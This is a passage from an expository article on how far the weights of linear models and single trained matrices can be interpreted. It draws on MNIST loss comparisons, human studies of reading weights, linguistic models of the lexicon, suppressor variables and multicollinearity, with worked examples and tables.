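where t_k is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If pixel i is blank in every training image, x_i is always zero and so is this rate. The data then never move the weight from its random starting value, unless the designer adds a penalty. Where pixels do contain ink, training adjusts the weights to separate the digits, and a weight that separates them well need not match the amount of ink in a typical digit. There is also no final value to reach, because a softmax probability approaches 1 only as the gap between the scores grows without limit.

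Harmonic loss instead uses the distance between the image and each row of the matrix:

d_k = square root of the sum of (w_ki − x_i)² over all pixels i

p_k = (1 / d_k^n) / (sum of 1 / d_j^n over all digits j)

Here w_ki is the weight from pixel i to digit k, and n is a fixed number that the designer chooses. The correct digit's probability reaches 1 when its row equals the image, because the distance is then zero. The row for seven cannot equal thousands of different sevens, so it settles near their centre. At a pixel that is always blank, any nonzero weight increases the distance to every image of the digit, so training normally drives that weight to zero.

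The cross-entropy network computes a linear score for each row of its matrix, while the harmonic network computes the image's distance from each row. A weight of 0.8 in the cross-entropy matrix means that one more unit of ink at that pixel raises the score by 0.8. In the harmonic matrix, it means that the row's typical image has 0.8 units of ink at that pixel, so adding ink there brings an image closer to the row up to 0.8 and moves it further away beyond that. The exact results of the previous section, such as the single worst-case shift for every image, therefore do not apply to the harmonic distances.

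The decisions of the two networks are more alike than their probabilities. Expanding the squared distance gives

−d_k² / 2 = w_k·x − |w_k|² / 2 − |x|² / 2

where w_k is row k. The last term is the same for every digit, so it does not affect which row is nearest. An ordinary single-matrix network with the same rows, and with offsets of −|w_k|² / 2, would thus choose the same digit for every image. A matrix whose rows look like digits and which classifies 92.49% of the test images correctly was available within the ordinary architecture all along, but cross-entropy training ended up with a different one.

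The same formula limits another claimed advantage of the harmonic layer. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* describes five points, each its own class, with one at the origin and the other four around it. The harmonic layer learned to classify all five, but the cross-entropy layer could not single out the middle point because its scores had no offsets, which made all five scores zero at the origin whatever the weights were. A single matrix can classify all five points if offsets are added to the scores.

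*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) also corrects the claim that harmonic loss does not depend on scale. Rescaling the image and all the rows by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, but rescaling the image alone generally changes them. The paper also tests other distances in the last layer of image classifiers and language models. Some did better on its measure of interpretability, which is how few directions account for most of the variation in the numbers entering the last layer. This measure does not show whether people understand the network better. The original MNIST comparison also rests on looking at images of the weights, and nobody tested whether the digit-shaped rows help a person predict or correct the classifier.

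### What people do with visible weights

Researchers have run such tests on other linear models, mostly with a handful of named inputs. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the answers of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand. The models used two to five inputs without real-world meaning. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a table of contributions, added it up and applied the sigmoid. They then had to say what the answer would be if one input changed, without a new table to fill in. Slack and colleagues analysed the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had fully tried:

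| Model | Correct for the original input | Correct for the changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns. For the original input, the difference between the logistic regression and the neural network was not statistically significant. The single matrix had a clear advantage only after an input changed. Even so, more than a third of the participants either made a mistake in adding two to five contributions and an offset or misinterpreted the total. The form may have made the task harder than necessary by calling for the sigmoid of the total, since the answer is yes whenever the total is at least zero.

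People tend to take shortcuts when they use weights to make predictions. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud while they used weights to predict a classifier's decisions. Some multiplied roughly and skipped inputs with small contributions. Others ignored the sizes of the weights and considered only their signs and whether each input looked high or low. In the main study, 340 people predicted decisions about wines or mushrooms with the help of weights, a decision tree or both. While the explanations were visible, people predicted the mushroom decisions correctly 66% of the time with the weights and 79% with the tree. The weights were easier to remember for wines, where the relationships were closer to linear. After the explanations were hidden, people who had learned the weights were right about the wine decisions 72% of the time, compared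 with 64% for those who had learned the tree. Showing three nonzero weights instead of six made no significant difference.

These weights only approximated a small neural network, agreeing with it in 90% of the cases shown, so even someone who read them perfectly would have made some mistakes. The sample was also selective, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

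Experts have this difficulty too. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) gave 36 AI researchers and practitioners the weights of logistic regressions with only two inputs. The participants could usually tell whether a change would raise or lower the predicted probability. When asked by how much, they most often answered "don't know", and few of the other answers were right. Most answers were correct when a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 replaced the sigmoid. The sigmoid was probably harder to handle because the participants did not know which kinds of model they were looking at.

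Predicting a model's output is different from noticing that the output is wrong. As mentioned earlier, people who saw the weights in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were sometimes less likely to correct the model's mistakes. All four experiments included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it charged the full $350,000 for each bathroom. They differed in how people came to the case:

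| Experiment | Participants | Setup | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

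In the first two experiments, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price in a milder case with two bathrooms, but people who saw them estimated the apartment's actual sale price less accurately. Visible weights did not help people catch the mistake in any of the four experiments. In the third experiment, people may have noticed the odd combination of rooms while making their own estimate, before the weights could distract them. That estimate also stayed on the screen. In the first two experiments, people instead saw their guess of what the model would predict, and those who could read the weights had already guessed too high.

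Later studies used additive models, which represent each input's effect with a curve instead of a single weight. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people forecast bicycle rentals and showed the curves to about half of them. Some participants had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model. Of these, 64% of those who saw the curves chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, which is not a significant difference. The average error was lower with the curves, at 109 rentals against 116, but this could also be due to chance. They estimate that detecting an effect this small would take about 1,300 people.

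Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, a preliminary study with 42 people. They deliberately trained a poor model, which for example predicted higher demand in strong wind. Participants saw the model's curves, and their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. In 33% of the questions, they also picked out the ranges where the model went wrong, twice the rate expected from guessing. But everyone saw them, so the study doesn't show how much the curves contributed. Participants also knew the model was flawed and had practised on 16 cases with feedback about the true numbers.

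In these studies, the researchers themselves had the clearest success with visible weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the large weight on bathrooms that their model would overvalue extra bathrooms when nothing else changed, so they constructed the overpriced apartment. They knew the model well and were looking for a case where it would fail, while their participants were estimating a price.

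## What the inputs and outputs stand for

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could predict where their apartment model would fail because they knew what bathrooms and dollars are. A reader can understand a weight only as well as they understand the input and output it connects. If the inputs or the outputs are numbers with no known meaning, the reader can see every entry in the matrix without knowing what any of them means.

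### A matrix from spelling to meaning

The Discriminative Lexicon Model is a computer model of how people understand and produce single words. Harald Baayen and colleagues introduced it in 2019. In its basic form, one matrix turns a word's form into its meaning and another turns meaning into form. In *The Discriminative Lexicon*, Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen present it as a way to study words with "simple or relatively simple but interpretable machine learning".

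In the matrix that maps form to meaning, the inputs are usually triples of letters or sounds. With # marking the edge of a word, "cup" consists of #cu, cup and up#. Each triple has its own input, which is 1 if the word contains the triple and 0 if it doesn't. The outputs form a meaning vector, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. A separate program computes these vectors from large collections of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

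Stacking the triples of all words, one word per row, gives a table C. Stacking their meaning vectors gives a table S. The model then looks for a matrix F such that

S = CF

Words form the rows here, so F is the transpose of the matrix W from the earlier sections, and each row of F holds all the weights out of one triple. No F fits a real vocabulary exactly, so linear regression finds the F with the smallest squared error.

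*An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming* (2025) illustrates the two tables with a vocabulary of "cup", "cut" and "cub". Suppose that their meaning vectors are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −2). These numbers are invented, and real vectors are much longer. The smallest weights that fit them are:

| Triple | Weight to dimension 1 | Weight to dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
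| #cu | 0 | 0 |
| cup and up#, each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cut and ut#, each | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| cub and ub#, each | 0 | −1 |

Adding the rows of #cu, cup and up# gives (1, 1), the vector of "cup". (Other weights would fit equally well, because cup and up# always occur together in this vocabulary.)

The model can also learn F one word at a time. After each word, a rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 subtracts the predicted vector from the correct one, multiplies the difference by a small learning rate and adds the result to the row of every triple in the word. Suppose that all weights start at zero and the rate is 0.1. After one encounter with "cup", its three triples each have the row (0.1, 0.1), and the prediction for "cup" is (0.3, 0.3). If "cut" comes next, the row of #cu, a triple that both words contain, changes to (−0.01, 0.19), which moves the prediction for "cup" to (0.19, 0.39).

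With enough repetitions, the weights approach the regression solution. Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen (2021), in *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning*, call this solution the end-state of learning. Unlike weights learned step by step, it does not reflect how often or in what order the words came up.

### Legible inputs, anonymous outputs

The model's developers give several reasons for calling it interpretable. Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen (2021) point out that the mathematics of regression is well understood and that the results don't depend on settings such as the number of layers. Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026), in *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, add that the model has no hidden nodes between form and meaning. Such nodes might be hard to interpret linguistically.

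These are good reasons to trust the calculation, but they don't explain what a single entry of F means. It is easy to see which words contain a triple such as up#, but a triple is rarely a meaningful part of a word. *The Discriminative Lexicon* avoids dividing words into stems and endings because linguists often disagree about where to divide them, and because one ending can have several functions. The English -s, for example, marks plurals, possessives and verbs. A triple's row in F therefore combines the triple's roles across the whole vocabulary.

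A single dimension on the output side usually has no name. Turning the toy example's meaning space by 45 degrees changes the vectors of the three words to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, −1.41). The row of the triple cup changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 0), so the triple now affects one dimension of meaning instead of two. The angles between all vectors stay the same, so if the model picks the word whose vector points in the most similar direction, its answers don't change. In that case, the answers are no reason to prefer one set of weights over the other.

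In some versions of the model, used when no suitable vectors exist, a program draws a vector of random numbers for each word and each grammatical function, then adds up the vectors that apply. The vector for the German "Aalen" ("eels" in the dative) is the vector for "eel" plus one for the plural plus one for the dative. The individual numbers are random and mean nothing, but the plural vector as a whole is meaningful because it shifts every plural noun in the same direction. Multiplying a triple's row by the plural vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products therefore shows how strongly the triple pushes towards the plural. Vectors computed from text also contain such directions. Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, found that statistical classifiers could predict the tense, number and case of Polish words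 from their meaning vectors far better than by always guessing the most common category.

The usual way to read the outputs is to look up the nearest words. The model compares its predicted vector with the vector of every word in its vocabulary and selects the word with the highest correlation. This makes the output as a whole legible, but it always produces an answer, even when no good one exists. For example, with the toy vocabulary, the triples #pu and pup in "pup" are new and have no weights, so only up# contributes, giving (0.5, 0.5), which points in exactly the same direction as the vector for "cup".

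An older version of the model had an output for each separate meaning, so every weight linked a visible triple to a named meaning. But this made all words equally unrelated, so "cup" was no closer to "mug" than to "cub". Meaning vectors restore the similarities, but their individual numbers don't correspond to named meanings. Tseng and colleagues take their vectors from the inner layers of GPT-2, an early language model, which yields 768 numbers for each word in its context. Their matrix has no hidden layers before or after it, but the meaning vectors come from a network with many.

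The choice of inputs and outputs also has a large effect on what the matrix can do. The 2021 study of 5,486 German noun forms compared several kinds of input, using the random meaning vectors described above:

| Inputs | Number of different inputs | Known forms understood | New forms understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sounds | 931 | 22% | 8% |
| Triples of sounds | 4,656 | 93% | 51% |
| Groups of four sounds | 9,068 | 97% | 53% |
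| Pairs of syllables | 8,401 | 99% | 20% |

When Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen kept the triples but used meaning vectors computed from the German Wikipedia, the share of new forms understood fell from 51% to 0.3%. Vectors computed from real text reflect grammar much less regularly than sums of random vectors do. They consider it an advantage that the analyst's choice of representations completely determines the results. This dependence also means that much of the explanation for a result lies outside the matrix.

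### What deep networks added

Heitmeier, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Is deeper always better?*, tested what the model loses by having only one matrix. They call linear mappings "highly interpretable and surprisingly powerful", and replaced them with deep ReLU networks on four sets of words:

| Language | Word forms | Main difficulty | Did depth help with understanding new words? |
|---|---|---|---|
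| English | 28,482 | Many different base words | Yes |
| Dutch | 13,675 | Many different base words | Yes |
| Estonian | 4,093 | Many forms of only 230 base words | Not reliably |
| Taiwan Mandarin | 7,349 | Tones as well as sounds | Not reliably |

The deep networks fitted the training words better in all four languages. In Estonian and Mandarin, this barely improved comprehension of new words, perhaps because Estonian endings are fairly regular and Mandarin words share fewer of their inputs. The English and Dutch sets are also the largest, which may have helped the deep networks in those languages.

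In the opposite direction, from meaning to form, the deep networks were more accurate than the single matrix in every language. Most of that advantage came not from depth but from a sigmoid on their outputs and a loss suited to yes-or-no answers, which the matrix lacked. A single matrix with both additions was almost as accurate as the deep networks.

Legible inputs help explain the English errors. The single matrix placed "slender" among comparatives such as "slighter", "sturdier" and "trendier", whereas the deep network placed it near "lithe", "graceful" and "lanky". "Slender" consists of the triples #sl, sle, len, end, nde, der and er#. It shares er# with all three comparatives and #sl with "slighter". A triple adds the same row to every word that contains it, so whatever er# contributes to the meaning of "sturdier" it also contributes to "slender". The other six triples would have to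 cancel this contribution, but their rows are also added to other words. A hidden layer can avoid the problem by responding to er# differently depending on the letters around it.

"Barriers" ended up next to "livelier" and "chattier" for the same reason, and "charming" next to "arming" and "harming". By contrast, the matrix did better than the deep network on "px" and "tv", whose triples occur in hardly any other words. Heitmeier and colleagues base this explanation on the lists of nearest words. One could also check it directly by measuring how far each of the matrix's seven rows for "slender" points towards the comparatives.

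The error may not be a defect. In experiments, people sometimes respond in much the same way to words that have an ending and words that only look as if they do, and a model that confuses the two might explain why. The error may also come from using spelling as the input. In recordings of spoken English, the ending -er varies more in nouns than in adjectives, but the spelling is the same in both. Heitmeier and colleagues suggest that a single matrix might be enough if its inputs described how people actually pronounce the words.

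They also compared the models with human reaction times in a lexical decision task, where people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. For each word, the researchers measured how closely a model's predicted meaning correlated with the correct one and used this to predict the average reaction time. When training ignored how common the words were, the deep network predicted reaction times better than the matrix for Dutch but not for English. A matrix trained with word frequencies did better than either, and a deep network trained with word frequencies did best. Higher accuracy did not guarantee better predictions, since a deep network that got 99% of the Dutch words right predicted reaction times less well than one that got 92% right.

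The single matrix predicted individual responses better than deep networks did. *How trial-to-trial learning shapes mappings in the mental lexicon* (Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen, 2022) used data from 78 people who had judged words from a set of about 28,000. It simulated each person's session and updated the matrix after every response, as in the example of "cup" and "cut". For most people, the updated matrix predicted reaction times better than a fixed one. The 2024 study repeated the analysis with deep networks for 39 of these people, and the matrix fit better for all of them. One possible reason is that a deep network makes smaller errors to begin with and spreads each correction over more weights, so a single word has less effect on its later predictions.

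### The past-tense network of 1986

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) built a network that used one trained matrix to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. A fixed encoder switched on a set of input units, each standing for a triple of phonetic features. The matrix computed a score for each output unit, and a sigmoid turned the score into the probability that the unit would switch on. A fixed decoder converted the resulting pattern back into sounds.

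Training changed only the matrix and the output units' thresholds, which act as offsets. When an output unit was wrongly off, its weights from all active inputs rose by a small fixed amount, and when it was wrongly on, they fell by the same amount.

The network made some of the same errors as children, who often say "came" and "went" at first, then "camed" and "goed", and later return to the correct forms. Rumelhart and McClelland used it to argue that behaviour can follow a rule that is not written anywhere in the mechanism. This seems to conflict with the view that a single matrix is easy to interpret. Researchers could inspect every weight, but no single weight amounted to "add -ed". The rule appeared only in the combined effect of many weights.

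In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique, much of it about how the inputs were coded. A set of triples records which triples a word contains, but not where or how often they occur. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means perfectly straight, but both words contain exactly the same triples, so no choice of weights can separate them. "Slit" and "silt" sound alike to English speakers but have no triple in common. The letter triples of the Discriminative Lexicon Model have the same two weaknesses, although words like "algal" and "algalgal" are rare in the languages it is usually applied to.

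### One trained matrix behind a fixed network

The designers of the past-tense network chose what each unit in its fixed encoder should detect, but nobody makes that choice in reservoir computing. The inputs pass through a fixed network of nonlinear nodes, often a physical device such as a laser, and training adjusts only the weights from these nodes to the outputs. An extreme learning machine works the same way, using an ordinary hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values. Both have a single trained matrix, and their outputs are linear in the values that reach it.

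Skalli, Sunada and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network*, compared such a network with two alternatives on MNIST:

| Network | What training adjusts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels connected directly to digits | The only matrix | About 93% |
| 100 hidden nodes, random incoming weights | The last matrix | About 87% |
| 100 hidden nodes | Both matrices | About 97.5% |

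The random network's last matrix is harder to read than the direct network's matrix, even though it has 1,000 weights instead of 7,840. Each weight in the direct network links one pixel to one digit, while each weight in the random network's last matrix links a digit to a node that mixes all 784 pixels in arbitrary proportions and then applies a nonlinear function. We can look up those proportions, but the nonlinear function prevents us from multiplying the random layer's matrix by the last one to get a single table from pixels to digits.

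The random network's accuracy did not make up for this at that size, because it became more accurate than the direct network only with more than 300 nodes. It also needed roughly 30 times as many nodes as a fully trained network to reach the same accuracy. Skalli and colleagues value such designs because they are easy to build in hardware. The number of trained matrices is a poor guide to whether anyone can understand a network, though it is a good guide to how hard the network is to train.

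### Linear in learned coordinates

Training can also shape what lies on both sides of the matrix. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, place a matrix A between two invertible neural networks, that is, networks whose calculation one can run backwards. They call the result a Linearizer:

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x))

The network g_x maps the input to new coordinates, the matrix A multiplies them, and the inverse of g_y maps the result to an output. The whole function f can be strongly nonlinear under ordinary addition, but it is exactly linear if addition and scaling are redefined. Two inputs are added by mapping both with g_x, adding the results, and mapping the sum back. Scaling works the same way, and the operations on outputs use g_y instead.

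A Linearizer's matrix can be easy to understand without explaining what the network does. For example, the function f(x) = x³ is not linear, but it becomes a Linearizer if g_x cubes its input, A is 1 and g_y leaves numbers as they are. The function is then linear in the new coordinates, but multiplying by 1 explains nothing about cubing. The same construction works for any invertible function, because g_x can be the function itself.

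Berman and colleagues prove that a Linearizer can fit any finite set of examples as closely as one likes. In their proof, g_x maps the training inputs to the points 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line. The matrix A passes these points to the inverse of g_y, which maps each one to the desired output. The same A works for every data set with the same number of inputs and outputs, even one with random outputs, so it cannot contain anything the network has learned.

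In general, A need not contain much information. If g_x and g_y are separate networks, g_x can absorb the input patterns of A's singular value decomposition, g_y can absorb the output patterns, and the two can also absorb the singular values. A then becomes a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and we can learn only the number of ones from it, which is the number of independent directions that pass through.

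The matrix matters more when inputs and outputs share one network g. Any change g makes to the inputs must be reversed at the output, so A keeps properties that g cannot remove. A also matters when several matrices share the same pair of networks. Berman and colleagues built a type of image generator that normally improves an image in many small steps. In the shared coordinates each step is a matrix, so they could multiply all the steps into one. The images from 100 steps and from the single combined step were almost identical. In another experiment each artistic style had its own matrix, and averaging two matrices blended the styles. These results are useful, but they require only calculating with A, not knowing what its entries stand for.

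The Discriminative Lexicon Model also relies on learned coordinates, since a program learned its meaning vectors from text. But those vectors existed before the matrix was fitted, and the matrix could have fitted them poorly. When one matrix recovers the meanings of most words, that is therefore evidence about language. Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen conclude that systems of word forms are surprisingly simple, and they treat the words the matrix gets wrong as clues to what is hard to learn. A Linearizer is linear whatever the data are like, so its linearity is not evidence about the data.

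### Whether the matrix is to blame

So far, the readability of a matrix has depended on what its inputs and outputs stand for. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that deep learning models are hard to understand because of their subject matter, not because they consist of huge tables of numbers. According to the essay, a model that predicts all human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent most of what people write about, so it would be hard to understand in any form. The essay also argues that matrices are the easiest to study of the known ways to build such a system, since one can at least read and copy every number.

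A commenter replied that if researchers can translate a network into a simpler program, someone could in principle have written that program directly. The essay's author answered that being able to translate the network doesn't mean anyone could have found the program another way. For example, one can rewrite a ReLU network as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs, but the tree may be enormous, and methods for training trees might never find it. The commenter still agreed that most of the complexity comes from the domain.

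The Linearizer supports part of this argument, because putting a complicated function into linear form only moved the complication elsewhere. The smaller examples show that the domain is not the only thing that affects how readable a model is. The two MNIST matrices described earlier had the same task, the same size and nearly the same accuracy, but only one had rows that looked like digits. The direct and random networks also classified the same images, and the less accurate one was harder to read. A difficult domain may limit how simple an accurate model can be, but many models are harder to read than their domain requires.

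## Correlated inputs and what a weight measures

People can misread a weight even when every input and output has a clear name. A weight specifies exactly what the model does with an input, but people also use it to judge how the input relates to the target, the real quantity that the score should match. If the inputs are correlated, the weight may not indicate that relationship at all.

### An input that only cancels noise

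Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a minimal example. One sensor on a person's head picks up a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

To recover s, a linear model only has to subtract x2 from x1, so its weights are (1, −1). Let s be 1 or −1 and d be 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally common:

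| s | d | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

On its own, x2 predicts s no better than chance, because each value of x2 occurs equally often with s = 1 and s = −1. Yet x2 has as large a weight as x1. These are the only weights that fit all four rows, so the size of x2's weight is not an accident of training.

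An input like x2 is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the target, but it gets a weight because it cancels noise in another input. Its weight can be larger than the informative input's. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct answer, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

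Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general rule for two inputs of which only x1 carries the signal. If the noise in the inputs has standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation c, the best weights satisfy

w2 / w1 = −c × σ1 / σ2

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. There is no upper limit, because the ratio grows as σ2 shrinks.

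Suppressors also occur outside the laboratory. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model has to correct for age. If normal pressure rises by half a point per year, the model might subtract 0.5 times the age from the measured pressure. A reader could easily mistake this negative weight for evidence that older people are less likely to have the disease.

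### From weights to activation patterns

The 2013 paper also offers a remedy, which is to ask how the signal shows up in the inputs instead of how to extract it from them. Write z for the model's score and assume that all quantities have a mean of zero. Each input then splits into a part proportional to the score and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with it:

x_i = a_i z + e_i

Multiplying both sides by z and averaging over all cases removes the remainder and leaves

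a_i = Cov(x_i, z) / Var(z)

The numbers a_i form the activation pattern, which shows how strongly each input reflects the score. Since z = Wx, one can compute the pattern from the weights and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. For several outputs the formula is

A = Σ Wᵀ Σ_z⁻¹

where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the scores.

In the example, x1 has a variance of 5, x2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The score has a variance of 1. The pattern is therefore

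a1 = 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

a2 = 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

and this is correct, because the signal is present in x1 and absent from x2. If the inputs had been uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern would have been the weight times the input's variance, divided by the variance of the score. Weights and patterns would then have agreed in sign.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated data sets with 64 sensors, in which a strong disturbance partly overlapped with the signal. The weights of logistic regressions had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true layout of the signal. Penalizing the absolute weights raised this to 0.65, and penalizing the squared weights raised it to 0.76. The patterns computed from the weights reached at least 0.96 with or without a penalty. In real recordings of electrical brain activity, a single source in the brain explained each pattern almost perfectly,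 as one would expect from the physics of the skull, but explained the weights poorly.

A pattern cannot be computed from W alone, because the covariance matrix comes from data. The pattern also describes the model's score, which approximates the real signal well only if the model extracts that signal well. For example, if a model receives only x1, its best weight is 0.2, and its score still contains much of the disturbance. The formula then gives the pattern (5, 4), so x2 appears to matter although it is unrelated to the target and the model does not receive it. If the signal is correlated with some other process, the pattern will also highlight inputs that reflect only that process.

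In ordinary least-squares regression, the errors are uncorrelated with every input, so an input's covariance with the score equals its covariance with the target. One can therefore calculate the pattern without training a model, from each input's covariance with the target. Haufe and colleagues note that the regression improves the prediction but not what one can learn about the individual inputs. With penalties or other losses, the pattern calculated from the model can differ from the one calculated without it.

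*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) proposes a different remedy, interpreting only a model's accuracy and not its weights. A model trained on x2 alone would be right half the time, which correctly suggests that x2 carries no information. But this requires training a separate model for each input or group of inputs of interest.

### Why some weights change from sample to sample

A suppressor's weight is stable, but people misinterpret it. Weights can also be unstable when there is multicollinearity, meaning some inputs are nearly predictable from the others.

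A short calculation shows by how much. Assume that each input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the target y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance v. Predict input i from all the other inputs by linear regression, and let r_i be the part that this prediction misses. Only r_i can reveal a separate effect of input i, and the least-squares weight is

w_i = (sum of r_i × y over all cases) / (sum of r_i² over all cases)

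For given inputs, the noise in y is the only thing that can make this weight vary, and it contributes a variance of

Var(w_i) = v / (sum of r_i² over all cases)

If the other inputs explain a share R_i² of the variance of input i, the sum over N cases equals N(1 − R_i²). This gives

Var(w_i) = (v / N) × 1 / (1 − R_i²)

The last factor is the variance inflation factor. It is 1 for an input that the others cannot predict, 10 if they explain 90% of its variance and 100 if they explain 99%. At a factor of 100, estimating the weight takes 100 times as many cases as it would for an independent input, for the same precision. If the true relationship is not linear, the choice of cases can make the estimate vary more, so the formula gives a lower limit on its variance.

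### Opposite signs for nearly identical inputs

More data makes the weights stable, but it doesn't necessarily make them easy to read. The reason lies in the correlation matrix C, which lists the correlation between every pair of inputs. One can split it into perpendicular patterns u_k of length 1, called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue λ_k, which measures how much the inputs vary along that pattern. If ρ is the list of correlations between each input and the target, and the target has also been scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the least-squares weights are

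w = sum over k of (u_k·ρ / λ_k) u_k

Dividing by λ_k enlarges the patterns along which the data hardly vary. For two inputs with a correlation of r, the sum x1 + x2 has the eigenvalue 1 + r and the difference x1 − x2 has the eigenvalue 1 − r. When the inputs are nearly identical, 1 − r is tiny, so even a slight difference between their correlations with the target pushes the weights in opposite directions. These are the weights for r = 0.99:

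| Correlation of x1 with the target | Correlation of x2 with the target | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

A change of 0.01 determines which input gets the negative weight, although both are clearly positively related to the target. The choice of weights also has little effect on accuracy. In the first row, the best weights explain 36.1% of the target's variance, while weights of 0.30 each would explain 35.6%. When neighbouring inputs in a series are correlated, the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues tend to alternate in sign along it, and so do the weights.

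Sharma, Liu and colleagues tested this in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (June 2026) on two data sets from physics:

| | Superconductors | Glass-forming liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 21,263 materials | 40,000 simulated particles |
| Target | Temperature below which resistance vanishes | How far a particle moves |
| Inputs | 81: ten statistics for each of eight properties of the elements, plus the number of elements | 60: six properties of a particle's surroundings, each averaged over ten distances |

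They drew 500 random samples from each data set and fitted a linear regression to each one. With 10 cases per input, many weights varied from sample to sample by about their average size or more. A researcher with only one of these samples could not have relied on the weights, even though the predictions were good.

With 200 cases per input, the weights varied much less. The regressions explained about 74% of the target's variance in both the training data and new data, so they were not overfitting. Yet the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass kept the opposite signs mentioned earlier, and in the glass data, the signs alternated between averages of the same property over similar distances. The weights were more stable but no more plausible as measures of importance. One of the largest weights in the superconductor data belonged to the weighted mean of atomic radius, which has a variance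 inflation factor of around 10,000.

Opposite signs on two similar inputs are not necessarily a mistake, because the difference between the inputs can be informative. The formula 0.80 x1 − 0.20 x2 equals 0.30 (x1 + x2) + 0.50 (x1 − x2), which includes that difference. For example, the mean of a compound's atomic masses exceeds their geometric mean by more when the masses differ more, so two weights of opposite sign might reflect the spread of the masses. But the data set also contains several direct measures of spread, so one would have to examine all of these weights together to find out.

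### What ridge regression repairs

Ridge regression, the penalty on squared weights mentioned earlier, changes one thing in the formula for the weights. It divides by λ_k + α instead of λ_k, where α is the strength of the penalty. Patterns with eigenvalues far above α stay almost the same, while those far below it nearly disappear. For the first row of the table above, the results are:

| Penalty strength α | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Share of variance explained |
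|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 36.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 35.6% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 31.6% |

The first three rows predict almost equally well, but the first suggests that x2 lowers the score, the second that it hardly matters, and the third that it is nearly as important as x1. Accuracy gives little reason to prefer one reading over the others.

In the physics data, a penalty of 0.1 gave good predictions and much steadier weights even with only 10 cases per input, and most weights had the same sign as their input's own correlation with the target. Data on wine, body temperature, household energy use, online news and the El Niño climate pattern followed the same trend. Sharma and colleagues also prove that, with a penalty of α, a version of the variance inflation factor for ridge regression cannot exceed 1/(4α) for any input, so a penalty of 0.025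 keeps it at or below 10, a common threshold for severe multicollinearity.

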